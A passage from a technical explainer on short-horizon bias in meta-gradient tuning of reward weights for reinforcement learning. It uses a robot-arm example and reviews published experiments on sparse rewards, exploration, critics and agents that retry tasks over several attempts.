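The changeover occurs at a β of roughly 8. The slower tuner gives better results because it optimizes the wrong objective less effectively. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in early experiments, where poor tuning could leave the settings stuck at values that happened to work well. They warned against relying on this, because any improvement in the tuner would then make training worse.

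Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, ran an experiment with much the same structure. An agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm was worth 0.04 and eating a fish 1.0, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent updated its estimates after every time step, so a lifetime of 25,000 steps included 25,000 updates. Sorg searched for the best training rewards for lifetimes of between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

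| Length of life | Best reward for eating worms | Best reward for eating fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

For lifetimes in the middle range, the agent could have learned to fish, but too late to benefit, so the best reward kept it away from the fish. The agent with the best reward for 26,000 steps needed about 12,000 to learn to fish, and its total caught up with the worm-eater's only around the end of its life. A tuner that evaluated rewards after 25,000 updates would therefore penalize fishing in a run of 50,000, even though its horizon is half the lifetime. The crossover also depended on the learner, because an agent that took more random actions was more likely to eat the worm on the way and so needed a longer life before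 fishing was worth learning.

The size of the error has no general limit. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a related case, in which the learner cuts off an episode's rewards after a fixed number of time steps. In a simple chain of states with a quick and a patient action at each, the policy that is best on the shortened return can fall short of the best full return by any amount, depending on the size of the reward that comes after the cutoff.

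### Too low or too high?

In the tossing example, the short horizon makes the proxy's weight too low. If we swap the roles, so that the proxy rewards tossing and the true reward alone would lead to careful practice, every slope changes sign. At w = 0.5, the slope is now +0.01 for K = 5 and −0.75 for K = 100, so the same short-horizon tuner raises the weight of a proxy it should remove.

The same robot could plausibly show both errors. A proxy for a steady grip may bring no successes until the arm can also place the cup, so its weight will come out too low. A proxy for having the hand near the cup helps an untrained arm at once but may later reward hovering there, so its weight will come out too high as long as the tuner's horizon covers only the early benefit. The reaching-speed example was an error of this second type.

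The bias is more predictable when tuning learning rates, because noise makes small steps look good in the short run. But its direction still depends on the set-up. When Wu and colleagues used the same batch of data throughout the lookahead, which kept the tuner from accounting for the noise, the step sizes grew far too large and made training unstable.

A designer therefore can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed amount to every weight. The sign of the bias depends on when each proxy gives reward compared with the behaviour it displaces, and to work that out the designer would need to know the long-run result. The designer also can't infer the sign from the policy that the proxy would eventually produce. Bahrpeyma describes settings in which a proxy whose form leaves the best policy unchanged still makes performance substantially worse during learning.

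An error in either direction can be expensive, as with the thirst penalty of Singh and colleagues, which helped only within a narrow band.

Many agents receive a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of their choice of actions, so that they keep exploring. This widely used proxy usually lowers the return at first, because the agent acts more randomly, and raises it later through whatever the agent discovers. A short horizon includes the early loss but leaves out most of the later gain, so tuning with one tends to lower the weight on the bonus.

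### When can later tuning repair the error?

An online tuner can revise the reward weights many times. Whether that helps depends on how the early weights have changed the policy, and the A matrices from the previous section give a first indication. In the reaching-speed example every A_i is 0.5, so each update halves the effect of past weights. If a bad weight has pushed the policy too far, the policy soon recovers once w is right.

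In the tossing example, every A_i is 1. Old practice neither fades nor grows, and time spent on the shortcut cannot be recovered. If someone notices the error after m updates with w = 0 and sets w = 1 for the rest of a 100-update run, the final success rate is 0.0025m + 0.0001(100 − m)².

| Updates before the correction | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.38 |
| 75 | 0.25 |
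| Never corrected | 0.25 |

After 75 updates, a correction comes too late to help, because the careful route needs 25 updates to catch up with tossing. The correction therefore helps only if the tuner's slope changes sign while enough of the run is left for the careful route to catch up.

Real policies can do worse than this, because practising one behaviour often makes another less likely. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) showed the result in simulated robots that learn to walk, run or hop. They trained populations of 32 agents, ranked them every million time steps, and tuned the learning rate and the weight on the entropy bonus. For comparison, they trained 32 agents with fixed random settings. The table gives the scores after 50 million and one billion steps.

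| Robot | Random, 50 million | Tuned, 50 million | Random, 1 billion | Tuned, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

At 50 million steps, the tuned population is level or ahead on four of the five robots. By one billion, after about 950 more opportunities to retune, it has fallen behind on all but the Hopper and has hardly improved on Walker2D. Doulazmi and colleagues describe a cycle in which agents with low learning rates and little exploration refine their existing behaviour, outscore the others, and replace them. One Humanoid run stopped improving after 340 million steps. The researchers give running on one leg as an example of the behaviour this robot gets stuck in, because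 every small departure from it loses a lot of reward.

Copying the best agents also makes a population more uniform, which could explain the stagnation even if the tuned settings were good. Doulazmi and colleagues tested this by holding the settings fixed and allowing only copying. On some robots, copying alone did worse than independent training. But on HalfCheetah and Walker2D it did better, and adding tuning made the results worse, so the short-sighted choice of settings is the likelier cause for those two robots. Giving some agents up to 50 times longer between rankings, and protecting their settings from the others, raised the final Walker2D score to 9,545.

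The mathematics of policy gradients explains why a policy can stay on a shortcut for so long. In a typical *softmax* policy, each action has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. With one decision per episode and an exact gradient, an update changes the score of action a in proportion to

π(a)·(r(a) − J),

where π(a) is the action's current probability and r(a) its reward. An action that the agent rarely takes hardly changes, even if it is the best one available. Once the second-best action dominates, J is close to that action's reward, so the second factor is smaller too.

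*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei et al., 2020) demonstrates the effect with three actions. In both runs, the worst action started with a probability of 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. An arm with a lifetime of 5,000 updates would end before that happened. The two runs differ only in where four percentage points of probability lay at the start, and a few updates with the wrong reward weight could easily move that much.

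Mei and colleagues used exact gradients. An agent that learns from sampled actions faces an additional risk, which a follow-up, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), expresses as a *committal rate*. This is how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the agent happens to sample only that action. At a rate of 1, the probability left for all other actions falls like 1/t, which adds up to infinity over time, so the agent will eventually try something else. If it falls like 1/t², the sum is finite and the agent may never try another action. The paper proves that an agent can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate on inferior actions is low. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1, but variants that commit faster can make an early mistake permanent.

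A different inner loop can help the agent recover from such mistakes sooner. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, scale each term of the policy gradient according to how much better than average the action was and how unlikely the agent was to take it. For simple one-decision problems, they prove that a limiting form of the method escapes from near an inferior action in a time that grows only logarithmically as the best action's initial probability shrinks, whereas ordinary softmax policy gradient can take exponentially long. The outer loop still makes the same error, but the policy recovers from it within the run, which it may not do with ordinary softmax policy gradient.

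Lost exploration is the hardest damage for an outer loop to detect, because the evidence would come from actions the agent no longer takes. Rare true rewards make this worse, as the next section explains. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) found that ordinary meta-gradients reduced a policy's entropy over time unless the outer objective explicitly rewarded entropy. Language models trained by reinforcement learning lose entropy even without an outer loop. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid early collapse in entropy that limits exploration and undermines training.

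Falling entropy does not prove damage, however. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a model may have stopped making errors, dropped redundant ways of writing the same solution, or lost correct alternatives that it would need later, and that total entropy cannot be used to tell which happened. For the robot arm, a more direct check is to put the cup in the gripper and see whether the policy still sometimes sets it down on the shelf. If it does, a better weight can strengthen that behavior.

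## Why is the bias worst when the true reward is sparse and delayed?

A short horizon does more harm when the true reward is like the robot arm's, which stays at 0 until the end of a successful episode. There are five reasons for this, and not all of them are bias. Playing more episodes in each window of K updates would reduce variance but not bias, and if every episode still returned 0, there would be no signal.

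### Windows without a success

Suppose the arm succeeds in one episode out of 1,000 and runs 32 episodes per update. If the success rate stays constant, the probability of at least one success in n episodes is 1 − 0.999^n. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the measured success rate divided by the true rate.

| Updates K | Episodes | Chance of a success | Typical error |
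|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3% | 560% |
| 5 | 160 | 15% | 250% |
| 100 | 3,200 | 96% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 160,000 | 100% | 8% |

In 85% of the five-update windows, every return is 0, so a plain policy-gradient estimate of ∇J is 0 and w does not move. In the other 15%, usually a single lucky episode sets the direction, and the estimate is several times too large. The two cases average out correctly, so this cause adds variance and long stretches without signal, but no bias. Playing 640 episodes per update with K = 5 would help as much as raising K to 100. (A tuner that scores only the final policy, θ_K, uses one batch of 32 episodes, so its chance stays at 3% however long the unroll is.)

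Language-model training has the same problem. A common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every difference is 0. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that most groups carried no signal early in training on a sparse reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix real software bugs, with only about 5% of its attempts passing any test. After the engineers stabilised the run, it no longer collapsed, but its mean reward did not improve, going from 0.196 at step 16 to about 0.18 at step 146. These runs had no outer loop, but ∇J is one of the two factors in the one-step meta-gradient, so a tuner that estimated ∇J this way could not adjust any weight after a batch of failures.

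Delay adds more variance. When the arm does succeed, it gets a single reward for 200 actions, and the policy gradient credits them all almost equally. In the bug-fixing run, the final reward could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

The starting success rate matters more than whether the reward is binary. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward of 0 or 1 was enough to train a video model on mazes, which it already solved fairly often. The same kind of reward gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles, where the model's success rate started near zero.

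### Skills that pay only in combination

Suppose the arm has to reach, grip, lift and place the cup, and that each skill succeeds independently. The success rate J is then the product of four probabilities, and its slope in any one of them is the product of the other three. That slope is 0.001 when all four probabilities are 0.1, and 0.729 when they are all 0.9. A proxy that improves the grip equally fast in both cases therefore has a one-step dot product 729 times smaller for the weaker policy. Yet the weaker policy needs the proxy more, because it learns almost nothing from the true reward alone.

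To see how much the short horizon undervalues the proxy, let one weight w control proxies for all four skills, and let each update raise every skill by 0.01w. After K updates,

J = (0.1 + 0.01Kw)^4.

At w = 1, the slope of J with respect to w is 0.00005 for K = 1 and 2.33 for K = 80. Per update, the slope is about 550 times as large at the longer horizon. Both figures are exact, so the gap is bias that more episodes would not remove.

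The sign of the slope is still right in this example, and given enough time the tuner would slowly raise w. But a very small immediate drop in the success rate is enough to reverse the sign. Suppose the arm also succeeds through lucky tosses in 1% of episodes, and each update at w = 1 lowers that rate by 0.0001, or one success in 10,000 episodes. The slope for K = 1 becomes −0.00005, so the tuner lowers w, even though the slope for K = 80 is still 2.32. The slope at w = 1 turns positive at K = 4 but is only 0.00004 there, far too small to measure with a few hundred episodes. The shortcut example in the previous section had the same structure with two skills, and each further skill makes the early part of the curve flatter.

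The gradient is small for any task that the agent almost always fails, even if success is not a product of skills. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that if one outcome has probability p, the policy gradient has length at most G(1 − p), where G limits how fast any outcome's log-probability can change with θ. If the agent fails 99.9% of the time, the one-step meta-gradient is therefore at most 0.001αG times the length of g_proxy, whatever the agent learns from the proxy. An outer optimiser that rescales its steps could compensate for the small gradient, but it would magnify the noise equally.

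Long tasks reach this region quickly. An arm that makes ten two-way choices at random gets all ten right once in 1,024 episodes on average. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) used a chain like this, where one wrong action ends the episode, to show that the number of episodes an undirected agent needs grows exponentially with the chain's length.

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact learning times for a simpler task, in which the agent picks a number and tries to hit a target. The dense reward falls with the squared distance from the target, while the sparse reward is a narrow bump around it. If one agent starts three target widths away and another starts five, and both must get within a tenth of a width, the more distant agent takes 15% longer with the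 dense reward. With the sparse reward, the paper's formula gives about 720 times as long. (The width here includes the agent's own random exploration.) When the agent could also learn how to respond to varied inputs, the time with the sparse reward grew only with the cube of the distance.

### A critic with nothing to predict

Many outer loops record only a short stretch of experience and use a learned value function, or *critic*, to estimate the rest of the return. If the stretch covers 20 of the arm's 200 steps, almost all of a successful return has to come from the critic. Before the first success, a critic trained on the true reward has seen only zeros, so it learns to predict 0 everywhere. An arm holding the cup right above the shelf then scores the same as one pointing at the ceiling. This error is bias because recording more short stretches doesn't reduce it until some of them contain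 a reward.

Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found a related bias that affects even a perfectly trained critic. They tuned the discount γ instead of reward weights. The inner loop trained the policy and the critic with the current γ, while the outer loop judged the result with a fixed discount γ′, usually higher. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the outer loop should use

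r + γ′·V_γ′(s′),

where V_γ′ is the value under the outer discount. Existing methods used r + γ′·V_γ(s′) instead, because V_γ was the only critic they had.

For example, suppose a toss succeeds after 10 steps with probability 0.1, and careful placing always succeeds after 100 steps. With γ′ = 1, the toss is worth 0.1 and careful placing is worth 1. A critic trained with γ = 0.95 values the toss at 0.06 and careful placing at 0.006, which reverses their order. An outer loop that relies on this critic favors the toss, and nothing in its objective pushes γ up, although only a higher γ would correct the critic.

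Bonnet and colleagues tested this on a small task that rewards an agent for choosing a distant payoff. They started the discount γ at 0.95, deliberately too low, set the outer discount γ′ to 1, and supplied exact value functions so that the wrong discount was the only source of error. Two kinds of meta-gradient tuner failed to raise γ and settled on the short-sighted policy. Both solved the task once their outer loop used a value function with the outer discount. In the video game Snake, where the critics had to be learned and γ started at 0.8, the corrected tuner raised γ faster and learned faster, but the uncorrected one eventually reached the same return. The bias can therefore prevent learning or only slow it down, depending on the task.

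The remedy adds only a second output to the critic network. A common alternative, normalizing the advantages (returns minus predictions) to average 0 in each batch, removed the visible offset but left the meta-gradient pointing in the wrong direction.

A reward tuner can make an equivalent mistake by scoring policies with a critic trained on the weighted reward. Such a critic counts proxy reward as success. A separate critic for the true reward avoids this, but if that reward is sparse, the critic has nothing to learn from before the first success. A better critic also doesn't correct the error from truncating the meta-gradient. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also separates these errors, measuring the ones it studies against the truncated meta-gradient and treating the difference between the truncated and full meta-gradients as a further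 error.

### Exploration that pays off in later episodes

A robot arm that tries an unfamiliar grip will usually drop the cup, and its true return rises only later, if it learns to use what it found. As with the entropy bonus in the previous section, a short window includes the early loss in return but not the later gain. Averaging over more episodes doesn't correct this, so it is also bias.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) uses tasks in which the necessary horizon is easy to calculate. Its agents adapt by remembering earlier episodes instead of updating θ, so the number of episodes in the objective takes the place of K. In one task, the agent moves in the dark over a grid with hidden rewards, each drawn uniformly from between −4 and 2. Stepping on a new reward gives −1 on average. A third of the rewards are positive, and these average 1, so each discovery adds an average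 of ⅓ to every later episode if the agent returns only to the positive ones. It therefore takes three later episodes to make up for the initial loss. If the objective covers fewer, the agent maximizes it by standing still.

Norman and Clune's comparison methods failed even though their horizon was long enough. They maximised total reward over ten episodes but scored between −0.2 and 0.2, while the new method, First-Explore, scored 2.0. At the start of training, the agents could not yet return reliably to good squares, so exploring lowered even the ten-episode total. They learned to avoid exploring before they could learn to benefit from it. First-Explore trains one policy to gather information and another to use it, and combines them only after training.

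More recent work applies similar objectives to language agents, which often get a reward only when they finish a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a reflection and tried again with that text in its context. The paper's method, LaMer, credits an action with the reward from its own attempt plus the discounted rewards from later attempts. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary method tested, with both using the same number of attempts per training update.

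| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Choosing a training method by its first-attempt score would give the wrong choice on MineSweeper and WebShop. Both tasks have hidden information, and a failed attempt can reveal some of it. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, and LaMer has no first-attempt deficit. A longer horizon was not always better, since the best discount between attempts was 0.6 on Sokoban and WebShop and 0.9 on MineSweeper.

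*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shifts the emphasis further towards the last attempt. The task reward arrives only at the end of each attempt, and the method credits each attempt with its improvement on the one before. With task rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, the credits are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂, which add up to R₃. The method also discounts later credits by a factor of 0.6, so the cancellation isn't exact, and actions in the first attempt still get credit for about 0.4 of R₁.

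On WebShop, the MAGE agent solved 66.4% of tasks at the first attempt and 100% within five. On Sokoban, its success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. This measure counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so it can't fall, and some of the rise comes from having more tries. But by the same measure, the best ordinary method reached only 79.7% on WebShop and 71.9% on Sokoban. The gap was smaller on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where MAGE reached 91.4% and the best ordinary method 88.3%.

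Yang and colleagues also compared reward designs while keeping the sequence of attempts. Crediting each attempt only with its own result gave lower final success. Crediting it with the total over later attempts, as LaMer does, came close on ALFWorld (89.8%) but improved by only about 0.8 points across attempts on WebShop. The WebShop result is hard to reconcile with the table above, because LaMer reached 70.3% and did worse than the ordinary method in Yang and colleagues' runs, whereas Jiang and colleagues found it well ahead. Both groups used the same 4-billion-parameter model, but only Yang and colleagues let it reason at length before acting. It is therefore unsettled how best to weight later attempts, though both groups did better with some credit for them than with none.

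Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test the horizon more cleanly in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, where they trained a model to answer questions using a search engine. When they removed only the credit for later attempts, average accuracy over seven sets of questions fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, and training settled in poor local optima. Separately, giving no reward for the first two attempts raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on a harder set that needs many searches, but lowered it on all seven easier sets, where there was presumably less to gain from exploring.

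All three groups of researchers trained the policy rather than tuning reward weights, and their horizons were a handful of attempts, not thousands of updates. Their results support the mechanism, but they don't show how large the error would be when tuning reward weights.

### Few labels from experts

Sometimes the true reward is an expert's judgement. Suppose the arm succeeds 10% of the time with one weight and 12% with another, and an expert labels 50 episodes for each. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, three times the real difference, so the worse weight scores higher about three times in ten. The expert would have to label nearly 2,000 episodes for each weight to reduce the standard deviation to 1 point.

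This is variance, and more labels would remove it. But the usual ways of coping with too few labels reintroduce bias. For example, a designer can train a model to imitate the expert, but the agent may then learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues mention this danger when they argue against learned judges.

The designer can also change how the labels are spread over the run. With 1,000 labels for 5,000 updates, changing the weights every five updates leaves one label per change. Changing them every 500 updates allows 100 labels per change, but requires a derivative through 500 updates, and Vuorio and colleagues found that long unrolls have high variance. That variance is harder to tolerate when labels are scarce, which gives designers a reason to choose a small K.

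### When no true reward arrives

If the true reward is 0 throughout a window, the tuner gets no information about which weights are better. With plain returns, w stays where the designer set it, and the outcome depends on that initial value. But if the estimate includes a critic, w drifts. For instance, the critic may predict a return of 0.001, so every failed episode falls slightly below the prediction, and the update discourages whatever the arm happened to do.

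Drift from noise is less harmful than bias because its steps partly cancel. Suppose noise moves w by about 0.01 per change in a random direction, and a bias moves it by 0.001 per change, always in the same direction. After 100 changes, each has typically moved w by about 0.1. After 10,000, the noise has typically moved it by about 1 and the bias by 10.

Such a run first needs a success, and a longer horizon doesn't produce one. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore combines a learned reward with bonuses for exploration. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) instead gives a language model hints when its unaided attempts all fail. If each unaided attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, 16 of them have a 1.6% chance of including at least one success. If the last eight use hints that raise each attempt's probability to 0.1, the chance is 57%.

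However, a true reward is seldom zero until the first success. It often includes a small, frequent penalty, which biases the tuner when successes are missing. Suppose the true reward also subtracts 0.01 per episode for moving vigorously. At a success rate of 0.001, vigorous movement returns −0.009 on average and lying still returns 0. The penalty appears in every episode with vigorous movement, so even a short window measures it accurately. The tuner will lower the weight of any proxy that gets the arm moving, long before the first successes can show that movement is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues use a reward of this form, with small penalties for invalid actions and long responses and a large reward for success.

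Vastola and colleagues analysed the same trap for a learner without an outer loop. When they added a penalty for effort to their sparse reward, a second optimum, which they call quitting, appeared near zero effort, and agents that started close to it never reached the target. In the simplest version of their model, both optima can exist only if the target's width is less than about 38% of its distance from the resting position. Widening the target or increasing random exploration removes the trap.

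A small reward near the start has the same effect as a penalty. In a chain from *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one step to the left earns 0.001 and the far right end earns 1. With 20 states, an agent moving at random takes 262,144 steps on average to reach the large reward. Until then, the only reward it observes comes from going left.

### Dense rewards can mislead as badly

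Sparsity is not necessary for short-horizon bias. Wu and colleagues found it with a training loss, which gives a value at every update.

In Norman and Clune's simplest reinforcement learning task, an agent chooses among several levers 100 times and gets a reward after every pull. One safe lever always gives 0.5. The others average 0, but some give more than 0.5. In four out of five training runs, RL², an established method, learned to pull only the safe lever and scored exactly 50. First-Explore averaged 127.7. When Norman and Clune reduced the safe lever's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well. Rewards were equally frequent in both versions, so RL² failed in the first because exploring meant giving up immediate reward.

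A sparse reward by itself therefore mostly leaves the meta-gradient with too little information about which weight is better. A short horizon does the most damage when a small, frequent effect inside the window pushes the weight away from the value that would earn a large reward later. Sparsity also makes this mistake hard to discover. With a dense reward, a designer can train for longer with two different weights and soon see which is better. If the arm succeeds once in 1,000 episodes with one weight and twice with another, a reliable comparison takes more than 10,000 episodes for each.

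## If the bias is serious, why do one-step reward tuners often work?

Most published tests of one-step tuners use tasks where short-horizon bias is unlikely to do much harm. The true reward arrives in almost every batch of experience, and a proxy that helps after one update usually still helps at the end of the run. The tests also compare the tuned rewards with no proxy or a fixed one, rather than with the best weights for the whole run, so a biased tuner can still outperform the baselines.

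### Atari games and simulated robots

LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2018, uses a neural network to learn the extra reward. The learned reward lies between −1 and 1 for each action, and the one-step meta-gradient adjusts it after each batch of experience. A separate critic predicts only the true return, so the learned reward does not count toward the outer loop's objective.

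Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic, and trained the combination on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each. It beat plain A2C on all 15, by more than 10% on nine of them. On 13 games, it also beat A2C with a small constant bonus for staying alive. Each update used 80 steps, so a run had 625,000 updates, and each meta-gradient was computed through only one of them.

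Two choices made this test easier for LIRPG. First, it used games that A2C already played well but did not learn too quickly, so the true reward alone was informative. Second, the reported result for each game was the best from a search over the scale of the learned reward and one other setting, while plain A2C kept its defaults. That search had a full horizon because it compared scales by the results of complete runs. It set how much the learned reward counted overall, so the one-step gradient mainly had to find which actions to reward.

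The second experiment used the same settings for every task. Zheng and colleagues trained five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each round of training can change the policy. To make the true reward sparser, they withheld it and gave the agent the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG averaged significantly better than plain PPO over ten runs on four robots and worse on the fifth, Ant.

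This delay is in time steps, not policy updates. Each round collects 2,048 steps, so even the longest delay leaves about 50 delayed rewards per round. With a discount of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value. The experiment therefore tests whether a learned reward can give earlier credit to the actions that earned a delayed reward, but not whether the tuner can recognise a skill that produces reward only hundreds of updates later.

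LIRPG does the first job well. Zheng and colleagues found that a policy trained on the learned reward alone performed about as well on three robots as one trained on both the learned and task rewards. It did better on HalfCheetah and worse on Hopper.

### A weight for every state and action

Hu and colleagues started from a given proxy and learned a weight w(s, a) for each state and action. Their method, BiPaRS (bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping), needs to know how the policy responds to a change in these weights. They proposed three ways to estimate this:

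- *Explicit mapping* gives the weights to the policy network as an extra input and differentiates the policy with respect to that input. The derivative does not pass through any policy update, so K is effectively 0.
- The *one-step meta-gradient* is the K = 1 estimate from the first section.
- The *incremental meta-gradient* carries dθ_i/dw forward from one update to the next, using the recursion with the matrices A_i from the section on truncation.

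The incremental version takes by far the most computation, because each A_i contains a Hessian. They could compute it in their smallest task, where the policy had only about 120 parameters. For the Humanoid robot, they used a smaller policy network and left out the Hessian term. Every A_i is then the identity matrix, so at the last update the running total counts the proxy's effect on the first update in full, whether or not that effect has faded.

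The main test was cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The proxy gives 0.1 whenever the agent pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning, which helps to straighten it. Hu and colleagues averaged results over 20 runs of 1.2 million steps, with every weight starting at 1.

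When the agent could only push the cart left or right, plain PPO kept the pole up for about 170 steps and the versions with the proxy kept it up for nearly 200. When the agent could also choose how hard to push, the difference was small. A fixed weight of 1 also improved on plain PPO, so this test shows that the tuners identified a good proxy, but not that its weight needed tuning.

A second test reversed the proxy, so it subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole's lean decreased. With a fixed weight of 1, the policy stayed poor. All three tuners learned negative weights, which turned the penalty for good pushes into a reward. A third test used random proxy values between −1 and 1. The table gives the results for the cart with adjustable force.

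| Test | Explicit mapping | One-step | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful proxy, final average weight | Above 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Harmful proxy, steps upright | 130 | About 180 | About 180 |
| Random proxy, steps upright | About 170 | Lower | Lower |

With the harmful proxy, the two meta-gradient versions came close to the result of plain PPO without any proxy.

Hu and colleagues also tried a single weight for all states and actions. It learned better and faster than the three estimators when the proxy was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. It had only one number to find, and every episode gave evidence about it. The separate weights did best when the proxy was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left.

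The MuJoCo experiments used a proxy that often conflicts with the task, a reward for applying little torque at the joints. On Hopper, both meta-gradient versions did far better than the alternatives. The robot's torque fell and then rose, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the tuners first following the proxy and then reversing course. The policy could evidently recover from this early mistake, unlike the lost practice in the tossing example.

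### Why these tests are mild

The reward in cartpole is sparse because it comes at most once per episode, but most episodes can still carry information. PPO collects 20,000 steps per round, which is at least 100 episodes. If an untrained policy keeps the pole up for 20 steps, a round contains about 1,000 episodes, and nearly all of them can end with the penalty. The robot arm that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gives its tuner far less information.

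The penalty also differs between bad policies. The discount is 0.999, so a fall at step 20 lowers the return by 0.980 and a fall at step 40 lowers it by 0.961. A policy that improves slightly therefore has a higher true return, even though failures become rare only once the task is nearly solved.

More importantly, the proxy's short-run and long-run effects agree. Pushing towards the side the pole is leaning keeps it up longer, both after the first update and after the last. The one-step gradient therefore has the right sign throughout, and its short horizon does no damage. In the shortcut example, by contrast, the best weight after five updates was the worst after 100.

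The tuner mostly has to get the sign of the weight right, because the size hardly matters. At w = 1, the proxy can contribute up to about 18 in discounted reward over a full episode, while the penalty is never more than 1. The proxy already dominates training, so raising its weight to 1.5 or 1.8 changes the balance little.

The runs are also short when counted in updates. In the table below, a round means one cycle of collecting experience and training on it. (PPO takes many gradient steps per round, but the one-step formula of Hu and colleagues treats them as one update.)

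| Experiment | Steps per round | Rounds per run | True reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRPG, Atari | 80 | 625,000 | When the score changes |
| LIRPG, MuJoCo | 2,048 | About 490 | Every 10 to 40 steps |
| BiPaRS, cartpole | 20,000 | 60 | When the pole falls |
| BiPaRS, MuJoCo | 20,000 | 160 to 240 | Every step |

In cartpole, one round is a sixtieth of the run. On Atari, one round is a far smaller fraction of the run, but the frequent scores and the search over full runs help one-step tuners work.

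The setup of the harmful-proxy test also favored the method. Hu and colleagues set the learning rate for the weights 50 times higher than in the helpful-proxy test, so that the weights would move quickly away from 1. A designer who did not know whether the proxy was harmful could not have made that choice in advance. The tossing example showed how much the result can depend on this learning rate, the outer step size.

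One of their tests does examine the long run. They fixed the weights learned with the harmful proxy and trained a new policy from scratch. It learned faster than the policies trained while the weights were still changing, and ended up better than plain PPO. This shows that the weights were good for a whole run, not only for the next update. But the task was still cartpole, where a reward for straightening the pole is useful at every stage.

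### Can the incremental version expose the bias?

The incremental estimator seems like a natural check on the one-step version because it includes effects that the one-step version drops. If truncation did serious harm, we might expect the two to give different results. In cartpole, the weights differed somewhat (1.8 against 1.5), but both versions kept the pole up equally well, and both did well on Hopper.

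However, this comparison cannot reveal the more damaging part of short-horizon bias, because both estimators score the policy straight after the latest update. The incremental version includes earlier effects of the weights in its derivative, but its objective is just as short, so the two tuners can agree closely and both be wrong.

The difference between 1.5 and 1.8 is also hard to interpret. When successive effects point the same way, their running total is steadier than the latest effect alone, which could move the weight further without making it better for the long run. On Humanoid, the two versions also used policy networks of different sizes, which confounds the comparison.

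A direct test would compare the tuned weight with a range of fixed weights, each used for all 60 rounds. With one weight to vary, this would take only a few dozen runs. Hu and colleagues compared the tuned weight with only one fixed weight, w = 1.

### When the only early reward is a decoy

ExploRS (Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping), a method first published by Devidze and colleagues in 2022, shows more clearly what a one-step tuner learns. It adds a learned reward and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states to the true reward. The learned reward is r_w(s, a), where w now stands for the parameters of the reward function. The bonus is c/√N(s), where c is a constant chosen by hand and N(s) grows with the number of visits to states like s.

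To derive the update for w, Devidze assumes a simplified learner that keeps a separate score for each action in each state and takes one policy-gradient step. He also evaluates the true gradient at the policy before that step instead of after it. The learned reward then moves in the direction

E[ μ(s, a)·A(s, a)·∇_w( r_w(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s)·r_w(s, b) ) ].

Here μ(s, a) is how often the current policy reaches s and takes a, and A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the true return after taking a in s minus the policy's average return from s. The last factor compares the learned reward for a with the average learned reward in s. The update therefore raises the reward for actions that currently do better than average and lowers it for the others.

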